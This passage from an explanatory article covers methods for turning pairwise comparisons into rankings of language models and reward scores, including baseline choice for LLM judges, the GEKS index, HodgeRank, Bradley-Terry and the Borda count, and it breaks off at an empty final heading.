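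Twenty models form 190 pairs, so these percentages mean that AlpacaEval ordered 173 pairs as the human voters did and the round robin ordered 177. Without the length correction, the counts are 155 and 160. Replacing the fixed baseline with a round robin raised agreement by four or five pairs, while correcting for length raised it by 17 or 18. A developer with these judges and a fixed baseline would therefore gain more by correcting for length first.

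The round robin also needs 190 comparisons between models instead of 19, each over the full set of prompts. Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, called Swim (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). Swim first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a score. It then updates the scores, compares the new model with the one whose score is closest, and repeats this with new opponents. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked, so ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 comparisons between models. The correlation with human votes was nearly the same as for the full round robin.

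### Why the strongest and weakest models make poor baselines

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines which baseline to choose when a developer can use only one. Each of five judge models compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 judgments. From these, the researchers could extract 22 stars, each made up of one model's comparisons with all the others, and compare each star's ranking with the ranking from all pairs.

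With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a Kendall correlation of .957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with .818. Using Gemma as the baseline reversed 5 of the 231 pairs, and using o3 reversed 21. The weakest models were also poor baselines, so a plot of correlation against the baseline's rank is shaped like an upside-down U. With another judge, GPT-OSS 120B, the correlation for o3 was only .662. The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models, where the correlations ranged from .600 to .964. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), a version of the model AlpacaEval uses as its baseline, came second from last with .782.

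The gap between the best and worst baselines is larger when the standard is a human ranking. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper's text reports a drop of .19 in correlation, and its summary table lists .562 and .371. But the full list of baselines for the same judge runs from .581 to .324, a drop of .257. The human ranking also casts some doubt on using all pairs as the standard, because the all-pairs ranking has a correlation of only .495 with the human ranking, and six of the 22 single baselines do better. Comparing more pairs brings a ranking closer to the judge's overall opinion, but not necessarily closer to people's.

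Extreme baselines do badly because many of the comparisons contain no information about the other models. Suppose 21 models face the baseline on one prompt, and k of them beat it. The results separate each of the k winners from each of the 21−k losers, but they don't separate two winners or two losers, so k × (21−k) of the 210 pairs are useful. If 10 models beat the baseline, 110 pairs are useful. If only one does, 20 are, and if none does, no pairs are useful. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts provide no useful pairs when o3 is the baseline.

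Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative for two models if the two receive different verdicts against the baseline. The judges distinguished slight wins from clear ones, so two models that both lost to the baseline could still receive different verdicts. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of the comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best baseline. The Bradley-Terry rankings used less of this information because they reduced the verdicts to win, tie or loss.

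Uninformative comparisons increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. A developer needs 617 informative comparisons to detect that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of them. That takes about 1,012 prompts with the best baseline and 1,372 with o3 as the baseline, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are at most three models, and otherwise choosing a middling model as the baseline. Ten prompts were usually enough to identify the worst candidates. However, a model is middling only relative to the others in the set. As models improve, the best baseline changes, and the developer has to link old scores to new ones.

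### Clashing judgments and missing information

Base dependence has two separate causes in these experiments. The three-response example shows only the first, in which the judgments conflict and each choice of reference item leaves out a different part of the conflict. The second is saturation, which can occur even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose model P gives a better answer than model Q on six of nine prompts, but a much stronger baseline beats both on all nine. Both win rates are 0, so P and Q tie, although a weaker baseline might have separated them.

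Index number methods address only the first cause, because they can reconcile comparisons that disagree but can't recover a difference that the comparisons never recorded. Ratio judgments avoid saturation in principle, since an annotator can say that the baseline is worth 8 times as much as P and 16 times as much as Q. A scale that stops at "much better" can saturate, because the baseline may get the top grade against both. Comparing P and Q directly helps in either case, but the improvement comes from the new data rather than the index number method. Xu and colleagues' unstable rankings are therefore not a clean measure of intransitivity, since saturation could have caused part of the instability and a round robin reduces both problems.

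Developers face the same trade-off when comparisons supply the reward during training. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model makes several attempts at an open-ended task such as planning a trip, and a judge compares each with one reference attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that this method needs few comparisons but misses subtle differences between the other attempts, so they use it only to seed a knockout tournament. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead compares each new attempt with the current best, worst and median attempts. The best and worst would be poor references in a set as varied as Arena-Hard's, but one model's attempts at one problem are probably closer in quality, and the median gives middling attempts a reference near their own level.

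### Would human annotators do the same?

All the judges in these experiments are language models. No one seems to have run a comparable test with human annotators judging AI answers, so the size of the effect for people is unknown.

In theory, the choice of reference can change the ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a version of the Condorcet paradox in which two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If A is the reference, C ranks first and B last. If B is the reference, A ranks first, and if C is the reference, B ranks first. The reference always ranks in the middle. A single model may behave like a group of people who disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the cycles in a model's choices can come from a mixture of several orderings, each consistent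 in itself.

Experiments on perception provide more direct evidence about people. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, review a method in which a reference light is assigned a brightness of 10 and participants give 20 to a light that seems twice as bright. Researchers usually fit these ratings with a power curve, in which perceived brightness is proportional to physical brightness raised to some exponent. Engen and Levy found that the exponent tends to be larger when the reference is in the middle of the range than when it is near an end, for weights as well as lights, and three later studies replicated this. Moving the reference therefore stretches or shrinks the whole scale, which preserves the order of the items but changes which ones are rated twice as bright as others. Unlike in the clashes above, the reference changes the judgments themselves,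 so averaging over several references would blend the different scales without showing which is right.

Mertens and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people partly think in differences even when the task asks for ratios. Lights five and ten times darker than the reference should get 2 and 1, while lights five and ten times brighter should get 50 and 100. Each pair differs by a factor of two, but the gap is 1 point for the dark lights and 50 for the bright ones. When 20 participants also used a reversed scale, with smaller numbers for brighter lights, they gave more extreme ratings to the bright lights and less extreme ratings to the dark ones. If an annotator rated answers this way, their ratings would fail the reversal test even before being merged with other annotators' ratings. In a second experiment, participants first said which light was brighter and then by how much, always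 using numbers above 10, and the curve became close to a straight line. Developers could likewise ask annotators which answer is better and then how many times better, but they would have no physical measure to check the ratings against, as there is for brightness.

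## GEKS: averaging over all routes between two items

The GEKS method uses every item as the reference in turn and takes the geometric mean of the results. In the three-response example, B is worth 2, 2 and 1 times A in the three stars, and C is worth 2, 4 and 2 times A. The geometric means are 1.59 for B and 2.52 for C.

Each star compares two items through its reference item, which Balk calls a "bridge". For n items, GEKS is therefore the average over all possible bridges k:

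G(A,B) = [product over all k of I(A,k) × I(k,B)]^(1/n).

The bridges include A and B themselves. Since I(A,A) and I(B,B) are both 1, each of these two routes is the direct comparison. The direct comparison therefore "carries a double weight", as Köves writes in *EKS index and international comparisons*.

| Pair | Through A | Through B | Through C | GEKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B relative to A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.59 |
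| C relative to B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.59 |
| C relative to A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.52 |

The results now fit on one scale, because 1.59 × 1.59 is 2.52. They would not fit if the direct comparison counted only once. B would then be 1.41 times A and C 1.41 times B, which implies that C is 2 times A, but the formula would give 2.83. According to Köves, the Polish statistician Szulc started from this single-weight version and repeated the averaging until the results approached the GEKS values, which double weighting produces in one round.

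The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published the formula in 1924 and applied it to prices in five Italian cities in 1931. Éltető and Köves in Hungary and Szulc in Poland independently proposed it again in 1964.

The direct comparison makes up 2/n of the average, which is two thirds with three items but only a tenth with 20. Giving the indirect routes more weight helps if the comparisons differ only by chance. If every log comparison has an independent error of the same variance, the variance of the GEKS result is 2/n times that of the direct comparison, or 90% lower with 20 items. But if people judge different pairs by different standards, the indirect routes add evidence about something other than what the direct comparison measures. They also make the result for two items depend on the other items in the set, so GEKS fails the test of independence from other items, one of several it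 fails.

### Row means and base invariance

With logarithms, the calculation needs only one average per item. An item's score is the mean of its log ratios to all n items, including itself. In the example, with logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

| Item | Relative to A | Relative to B | Relative to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

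B is two thirds of a doubling above A, and 2^(2/3) is 1.59. To see why this always works, take the logarithm of the GEKS formula:

log G(A,B) = mean over k of [log I(A,k) + log I(k,B)].

If the bilateral index passes the reversal test, log I(A,k) is −log I(k,A). The right side is then B's mean log ratio minus A's, so

log G(A,B) = s(B) − s(A),

where s is the score. Differences between scores are always transitive. They are also base invariant, because every item enters the averages in the same way.

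Willenborg (2017), in *From GEKS to cycle method*, uses the same argument to compute GEKS in a spreadsheet. He also shows that GEKS leaves an already transitive table unchanged, since every route gives the same result. The Carli index fails the reversal test, so the shortcut does not work for it as it stands.

### The closest transitive scale

GEKS also solves a different problem. Suppose we look for the scores whose differences come closest to the log comparisons, by making this sum as small as possible:

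sum over all pairs of (log I(i,j) − [s(j) − s(i)])².

Éltető and Köves proved in 1964 that the GEKS scores minimize it. At the minimum, a tiny change in one item's score must leave the sum unchanged, which happens only if the errors in that item's comparisons add up to zero. For item B, this means

sum over k of (log I(k,B) − s(B) + s(k)) = 0.

If we choose the unit so that the scores sum to zero, the equation reduces to n × s(B) = sum over k of log I(k,B), so B's score is its row mean, as before.

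In the example, the annotators' three log comparisons are all 1. GEKS changes them to 2/3 from A to B, 2/3 from B to C and 4/3 from A to C. This spreads the cycle gap of 1 evenly, so each comparison has an error of 1/3 and the squared errors sum to 1/3. Each of the three stars has a single error of 1, so its squared errors sum to 1.

The even spread comes from squaring the errors. If we add up their absolute sizes instead, GEKS and the stars all score 1, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer GEKS. With more items, the two criteria can give different values. Suppose annotators judge four answers equal in five of the six comparisons, but someone judges B to be worth 16 times A. GEKS makes B worth 4 times A and the other two answers worth twice A. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors leaves all four equal. Jiang and colleagues recommend absolute errors when the data contain outliers,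 although the calculation is harder. Like taking the median of several annotators' ratios, this limits the effect of a mistake but can discard a correct judgment.

### When some pairs are missing

Row means can fail if annotators haven't compared every pair. Suppose they judge B to be worth 4 times A, C to be worth 2 times B, D to be worth 4 times C, and D to be worth 8 times A. No one compares A with C or B with D. B's base-2 log ratios are 2 against A and −1 against C, with a mean of 0.5. C's are 1 against B and −2 against D, with a mean of −0.5. Because B was compared with the weakest answer and C with the strongest, the row means put B ahead of C, even though annotators judged C to be worth twice as much as B.

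Least squares still works if we sum only over the pairs that annotators compared. The errors in each item's comparisons must again add up to zero, which gives one equation per item. For B, it is

2 × s(B) − s(A) − s(C) = 2 − 1.

The 2 on the left is the number of comparisons that include B, and the right side is the sum of B's log ratios. In other words, B's score is the average, over its comparisons, of the other item's score plus B's lead over it. An easy opponent therefore no longer helps. The four equations have these coefficients:

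| Item | s(A) | s(B) | s(C) | s(D) | Sum of log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The coefficients form the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal, −1 for each compared pair and 0 for each missing pair. The solution is −1.75 for A, −0.25 for B, 0.25 for C and 1.75 for D, so C is worth 1.41 times as much as B. The loop from A through B, C and D back to A has a cycle gap of 2 doublings, and the solution adjusts each of its four comparisons by half a doubling.

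The survey *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) describes how to fill each empty cell of such a table with the fitted ratio. Here, that makes C worth 4 times A and D worth 4 times B. The row means of the completed table equal the scores above.

The Laplacian has no inverse, because adding the same constant to every score in a solution gives another solution. *On the geometric mean method for incomplete pairwise comparisons* (2019) proves that adding 1 to every entry of the Laplacian makes it invertible if the comparisons connect all the items. Solving the equations with this new matrix gives the scores that sum to zero.

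Without that connection, no method can determine the scores from the comparisons. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, any distance between the two pairs fits the data equally well. Preference data for training often lack this connection because annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt. GEKS can put the answers to one prompt on a scale, but the comparisons don't show how an answer on tenancy law compares with a poem. A benchmark that treats whole models as items avoids this problem because the same models answer every prompt.

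If only one comparison connects two groups of items, any error in it shifts one whole group relative to the other. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, choose new pairs to raise the Laplacian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is low when few comparisons hold the items together. The choice depends on which pairs people have already compared, not on their answers. In their experiments, this method needed fewer judgments than choosing pairs at random.

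### All spanning trees at once

A spanning tree, such as a star, is a set of comparisons that connects all the items without forming a loop. Every spanning tree gives a scale that fits its comparisons exactly, because comparisons without a loop can't contradict each other. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) proves that the least squares scale is the geometric mean of the scales from all spanning trees, even when some pairs haven't been compared.

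The four-item loop has four spanning trees, each of which leaves out one comparison. Under these trees, C is worth 2, 2, 8 and 8 times A, and the geometric mean is 4, as before. A complete table of 20 items has 20^18 trees, or about 260 sextillion, but a developer can calculate the average over all of them from 20 row means. Averaging over all trees is useful when there is no good reason to prefer one set of linking comparisons to another.

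Bozóki and Tsyganok also use Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits to explain how much each route counts. When routes share no comparisons, each route's weight is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons in it, just as current divides between chains of equal resistors. In the loop, the direct comparison makes B two doublings better than A, while the three-step route through D and C makes them equal. The direct comparison gets three quarters of the weight and the long route gets a quarter, so B ends up 1.5 doublings better than A. The direct route gets double weight in the GEKS formula for the same reason, since it has one comparison and a route through a bridge has two.

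### Giving some comparisons more weight

Some comparisons are more reliable than others. In Balk's version of GEKS, each country has a weight, and the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean over the bridges. For answers or models, the weight could be how often people use each one. Prasada Rao generalized the method by giving every pair its own weight. This version has no explicit formula, so a developer has to solve the equations with a weighted Laplacian, even if no pairs are missing.

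A natural weight for each pair is the number of annotators who judged it. Jiang and colleagues use this weight, and it gives the same scores as fitting all the individual judgments at once. In the three-response example, suppose four annotators, rather than one, judge C to be worth twice as much as A. Each comparison then absorbs a share of the cycle gap in inverse proportion to its weight, which is 4/9 for each of the two single judgments and 1/9 for the comparison of A and C. B becomes 1.47 times A, and C becomes 2.16 times A, much closer to the four annotators' ratio of 2.

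In price comparisons, the weights seem to matter little. Balk cites experiments by Rao on OECD data from 1993 that found the results were not very sensitive to the choice of weights. Köves considers weighting by country unjustifiable, but found that it made the results only slightly worse. Weights determine only how a scale distributes the inconsistencies among comparisons, so they have no effect on a transitive table and little effect on a nearly transitive one. The price findings may not apply to annotators, because people's judgments of answers may well be less consistent than price comparisons.

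Counting annotators also treats them as equally reliable. *Purchasing Power Parities for Industry Comparisons Using Weighted Elteto–Koves–Szulc (EKS) Methods* (Rao and Timmer, 2003) proposes weights based on the reliability of each bilateral comparison. But *Standard Errors as Weights in Multilateral Price Indexes* (Hill and Timmer, 2006) notes that price statisticians have not agreed on how to measure this reliability.

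### The same method under other names

Researchers in other fields arrived at the same method. In the analytic hierarchy process, it is known as the row geometric mean or logarithmic least squares. Csató's Hungarian lecture *Az EKS-módszer karakterizációja* (2017) states that logarithmic least squares is identical to the price statisticians' method.

Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank for large, incomplete datasets, such as Netflix film ratings. It fits scores to people's average comparisons by weighted least squares. If each average comparison is a mean log ratio of scores, it is the logarithm of a Jevons index, so with complete data and equal weights, HodgeRank is GEKS applied to Jevons indexes. If everyone ranks all the items and the comparisons record only which item each person prefers, HodgeRank produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option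 points for its position on each ballot.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes this method, under the name HodgeRank, among those it uses to rank language models. The paper compares models by each one's share of wins minus its share of losses, not by ratios of value, but the least squares calculation is the same.

### Separating local and global cycles

HodgeRank also analyses the errors that remain after fitting the scores. It splits the log comparisons into three parts:

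- The consistent part consists of the differences between the fitted scores.
- Local cycles are clashes around triangles, where annotators have compared all three pairs.
- Global cycles are clashes around longer loops that triangles cannot account for.

These parts are orthogonal, so with equal weights their sums of squares add up to that of the original comparisons. In the three-response example, the original sum of 3 splits into 2.67 for the consistent part and 0.33 for the local cycles. Jiang and colleagues call the inconsistent share, here 11%, the cyclicity ratio. They treat it as a measure of reliability, because a ranking means little if most of the data consist of cycles.

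The four-item loop contains no triangles, so its whole clash is global. One more comparison would help locate it. If an annotator judges C to be worth 8 times as much as A, this agrees with the route through B, so the clash must lie among A, C and D. If the annotator says 2 times instead, the clash lies among A, B and C. Once annotators have compared every pair, any clash is local. Complete or nearly complete coverage of pairs is more common than one might expect, because different people's judgments fill different gaps. In the Netflix data, about 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but only 0.22% of film pairs had no viewer in common.

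Jiang and colleagues suggest, loosely, that when most of the inconsistency is local, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad order is sound. For example, diners may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

They tested the method on six films that viewers had rated in each of 74 months. Average ratings drifted over time, so they compared two films only when the same viewer had rated both in the same month. The cycle gaps make the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* uncertain. In two triangles that contain both films, a third of the gap was about four times the fitted difference between the films. *Witness* also ranked ahead when the comparisons used score differences or ratios, but *October Sky* ranked ahead when they used simple preferences.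 A developer could use the same check to find leaderboard entries whose order is uncertain.

The experiment's cyclicity ratios are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report 0.30 for simple preferences, 0.77 for score differences and 1.15 for score ratios. A ratio above 1 is impossible under their definition, because the squared errors of a least squares fit cannot add up to more than the squared data values.

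HodgeRank averages the judgments of each pair first, so its three parts don't capture disagreements that cancel out within a pair. Xu, Xiong and colleagues add a part to capture these disagreements, and another for annotators who favour whichever item comes first.

Recent models of preferences learn the cycles instead of treating them only as errors. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trains a model with separate transitive and cyclic parts on artificial preferences, in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The model learned to identify the best answer faster than an earlier model without the separation, and its final accuracy was higher. Because the researchers built the cycles into the data, the experiment shows that such a model can represent cycles but doesn't show whether real annotators produce them.

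### Two axioms that lead to the method

*A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* proves that only this method satisfies two conditions for complete tables of ratios:

- Correctness: if the table is already consistent, the method returns the values that produced it.
- Invariance on a triad: multiplying the three ratios around a triangle (B to A, C to B and A to C) by the same number doesn't change the result.

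Csató explains the second condition with a sports example. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same margin, these results give no reason to rank one player above another. Increasing all three margins equally, or reversing all three results, should therefore not change the ranking.

The three-response example shows how the proof works. Going around the triangle, the log ratios are 1, 1 and −1. The second condition lets us subtract 1/3 from each without changing the scores, which gives 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. These sum to zero, so the table is consistent, and correctness requires scores of −2/3, 0 and 2/3. Csató proves that such steps can make any complete table consistent. The steps never change the row means, so the result is always the GEKS scale.

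Saaty's eigenvector method, the original way to find values in the analytic hierarchy process, satisfies correctness but not invariance. It makes each item's value proportional to the sum of its ratios to all the items, with each ratio multiplied by the other item's value. In Csató's example, the comparisons put item 1 at 8 times the value of item 4 and rate every other pair equal. The eigenvector method gives items 2 and 3 the same value, 0.218. After a change around the triangle of items 1, 2 and 4, item 3 has a higher value (0.239) than item 2 (0.226), although no comparison with item 3 has changed.

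The two methods are still closely related. They agree on any table of three items. For larger tables, *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank* (Tran, 2012) shows that if we raise every ratio to a small power, apply the eigenvector method and then undo the power, the result approaches the row geometric mean as the power approaches zero.

Csató concedes that people may reject the invariance condition, since two of the three comparisons in a triangle may be accurate and the third may contain the whole error. Treating all three alike is reasonable only if we have no further information. Developers often know more, such as how many annotators judged each pair or which annotators are careless. If they use this information to weight the comparisons in a triangle differently, equal changes around the triangle affect the scores, so the method no longer satisfies the condition. The theorem also doesn't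 cover missing pairs. The four-item loop has no triangle to adjust, so the case for spreading the gap evenly there rests on the squared errors and the average over spanning trees.

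## Using GEKS on yes-or-no preferences, and how it differs from Bradley-Terry

GEKS takes ratios as input, but most preference data are choices, which we can turn into ratios by using odds. If annotators prefer B to A in a share p of their comparisons, the odds of B over A are p/(1−p), so a win rate of 2/3 gives odds of 2 and a win rate of 3/4 gives odds of 3. Odds always pass the reversal test, because swapping the items turns p/(1−p) into (1−p)/p.

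A developer can therefore use the odds as bilateral indexes. Each item's GEKS score is the mean of its log-odds against all the items, counting 0 for itself. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) fits scores to log-odds by least squares, which is the same calculation as GEKS when annotators have compared every pair. The paper assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that every pair has the same number of comparisons. If that number is large, no other method can have a much smaller worst-case error.

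The three-response example also works with choices. Suppose three annotators compare each pair, and two of the three prefer B to A, C to B, and C to A. All three odds are 2, so GEKS again makes B worth 1.59 times A and C worth 2.52 times A. But the 2 for B over A now means that twice as many people chose B as chose A, rather than that someone judged B to be twice as good.

### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

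In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that an annotator prefers B to A are v(B)/v(A), so the probability is v(B)/(v(A) + v(B)). Ernst Zermelo used this model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many ways to derive it. One of them, from I. J. Good, starts by requiring that the odds of B over A times the odds of C over B equal the odds of C over A. This is the index theorists' transitivity condition, applied to odds. If the observed odds satisfy it, GEKS and Bradley-Terry both reproduce them exactly, so the methods differ only in how they reconcile odds that violate it.

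Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. At the maximum, each item's actual number of wins equals the number the model expects:

wins of i = sum over j of n(i,j) × v(i)/(v(i) + v(j)),

where n(i,j) is the number of times annotators compared i with j. These equations have no explicit solution like the row means in GEKS, so a computer solves them in steps. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, describe Zermelo's own procedure, which repeatedly replaces each value by

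wins of i / [sum over j of n(i,j)/(v(i) + v(j))].

In the example, A has 2 wins, B has 3 and C has 4. If all the values start at 1, C is worth 2 times A after one round, 2.37 times after two and 2.48 times after three. The values converge with B at 1.60 times A and C at 2.55 times A, compared with 1.59 and 2.52 under GEKS. The fitted win rates are 61.5% for B over A, 61.5% for C over B and 71.8% for C over A.

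For a given number of comparisons of each pair, the Bradley-Terry scale depends only on each item's total wins. Suppose one annotator chose B over A, another chose C over B, and a third chose A over C. Reversing all three choices would leave every item with the same number of wins, so the scale would not change. Similarly, GEKS depends only on each item's total log-odds, so adding the same amount to the log-odds of B over A, C over B and A over C would not change its scale. This is Csató's condition of invariance on a triad.

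Bradley-Terry can also fail to give finite values. If an item wins all its comparisons, raising its value always makes the data more probable, so its best-fitting value is infinite. Finite values exist only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Fang and colleagues note that adding a ridge penalty on large values gives a unique finite solution whatever the results.

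### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast ranking chatbots with reward modelling. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each answer only once, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

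A reward model avoids this by computing each reward from the text. If its rewards for two answers are r1 and r2, the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula written in logarithms. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the method is still maximum likelihood estimation.

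As with GEKS, comparing answers to one prompt doesn't show how they compare with answers to other prompts, so the network has to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would provide the missing information.

GEKS on log-odds cannot use this kind of data directly, because if annotators compare each pair only once, every win rate is 0 or 1 and every log-odds is infinite. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, but this gives the winner of every pair the same odds of 3, so the size of each preference comes from the fix and not from the annotators. GEKS on log-odds is therefore better suited to benchmarks of whole models, where each pair has many comparisons.

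### What one lopsided pair does

The two methods nearly agree on the three-response example because its win rates are moderate and equally well sampled. Suppose instead that annotators compare each pair 100 times. B beats A 60 times, B beats C 90 times, and A beats C 99 times. No Bradley-Terry scale fits these results exactly, because if B is better than A, B should beat C more often than A does.

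| Pair | Observed | Fitted by GEKS | Fitted by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 37% | 55% |
| B over C | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| A over C | 99% | 97% | 94% |

GEKS makes A worth 1.70 times B, although B won their direct comparison and has more wins overall. Bradley-Terry makes B worth 1.22 times A. GEKS changes each log-odds by the same amount, which moves the 99% win rate by less than two percentage points but B's 60% win rate over A by 23. Bradley-Terry instead changes each win rate by five percentage points.

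Extreme win rates have this effect because odds grow very fast near 100%. As *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out, an increase of 0.099 matters little at a win rate of 0.5 but enormously at 0.9. The odds rise from 1 to about 1.5 in one case and from 9 to 999 in the other. A single annotator can therefore move the GEKS scale a long way:

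| Times C beats A, out of 100 | A relative to B, GEKS | A relative to B, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.83 |

One careless click on the pair A and C changes the GEKS result for A and B by about 25%, but changes the Bradley-Terry result by less than 2%. Bradley-Terry still has a finite solution when C never beats A, because C has beaten B and B has beaten A.

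Developers who use least squares often leave out pairs with infinite log-odds. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) does this in its version of HodgeRank. Leaving these pairs out discards the clearest results in the data, so an item gets no credit for beating another every time. The paper's formula also drops pairs that split exactly evenly, because it treats a log-odds of 0 as a missing comparison. An even split is good evidence that two items are close, so this loses useful data too.

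### Weights that bring the methods together

The equations show where the difference comes from. For each item, Bradley-Terry requires

sum over j of n(i,j) × (observed win rate − fitted win rate) = 0,

while weighted least squares requires

sum over j of w(i,j) × (observed log-odds − fitted log-odds) = 0.

Near a win rate of p, a small change in the log-odds changes the win rate by p(1−p) times as much. The two equations therefore nearly coincide if each pair has the weight

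w = n × p(1−p).

Each weight is also the inverse of the approximate variance of the pair's log-odds, so pairs with more precise log-odds count for more. In Hendrickx and colleagues' error analysis, a small error in a win rate p produces an error in the log-odds that is 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. The variance of the log-odds is then about 1/(n × p(1−p)).

In the lopsided example, the weights are 24 for the pair A and B, 9 for B and C, and about 1 for A and C. Weighted least squares then values B at 1.36 times A. This is much closer to Bradley-Terry's 1.22 than the plain GEKS result is, and it ranks B above A, as Bradley-Terry does. The remaining difference comes from using the small-change approximation for a large change, from 99% to 94%. This difference shrinks as the observed rates get closer to the fitted ones.

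The n in the weight matters when annotators have rarely compared one of the pairs. Suppose the win rates are again 2/3 on each pair, but 300 annotators compared A with B, 300 compared B with C, and only three compared A with C. GEKS still makes C worth 2.52 times A, because it gives the result from three annotators as much weight as each result from 300. Bradley-Terry and weighted least squares both make C worth 3.95 times A, close to the 4 that the two larger samples imply.

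Equal weights are easier to defend when every pair has a large sample. If 1,000 annotators compared one pair and 100,000 compared another, chance explains very little of any inconsistency between their results. More likely, people judged the pairs by different standards, and a larger sample doesn't make a standard better. Bradley-Terry would still give the larger sample about a hundred times the weight, so the items that a website happened to show most often would largely determine the scale.

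### The Borda count and mixed populations

A simpler method, a version of the Borda count, scores each item by its mean win rate against the others, without using odds. In the lopsided example, B scores 75%, A 69.5% and C 5.5%. When annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry always gives the same order as the Borda count, because items with more wins get higher values. GEKS also gives nearly the same order if all the win rates are close to one half, because the log-odds of a win rate p are then approximately 4 × (p − 1/2).

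The Borda count matters when annotators want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by their Borda count, so developers who train on many people's pooled choices are in effect using a voting rule.

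Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that the information is worth -1 unit to each of them and 20 units to each low-income student. Including it would give the average student 3.2 units, but users prefer to leave it out by 4 to 1, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

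The Borda count can rank options differently from their average values even when the majority agrees with the averages on every pair. Suppose 60% of people value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. A majority prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. But B's mean win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so Bradley-Terry puts B first. The 60% could put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which illustrates Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

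Switching to GEKS wouldn't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum's proof relies on a similar gap in the data. Two people can make the same choice on every prompt and still prefer different models because they care about different prompts.

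To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of values for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both parts gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The best new model did so for 13.4% when answers were scored by the low end of its predicted range, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. With the same model's average prediction, the figure rose to 32.1%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range, which lowers the scores of answers on which the judgments conflict.

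### How far apart the orders can be

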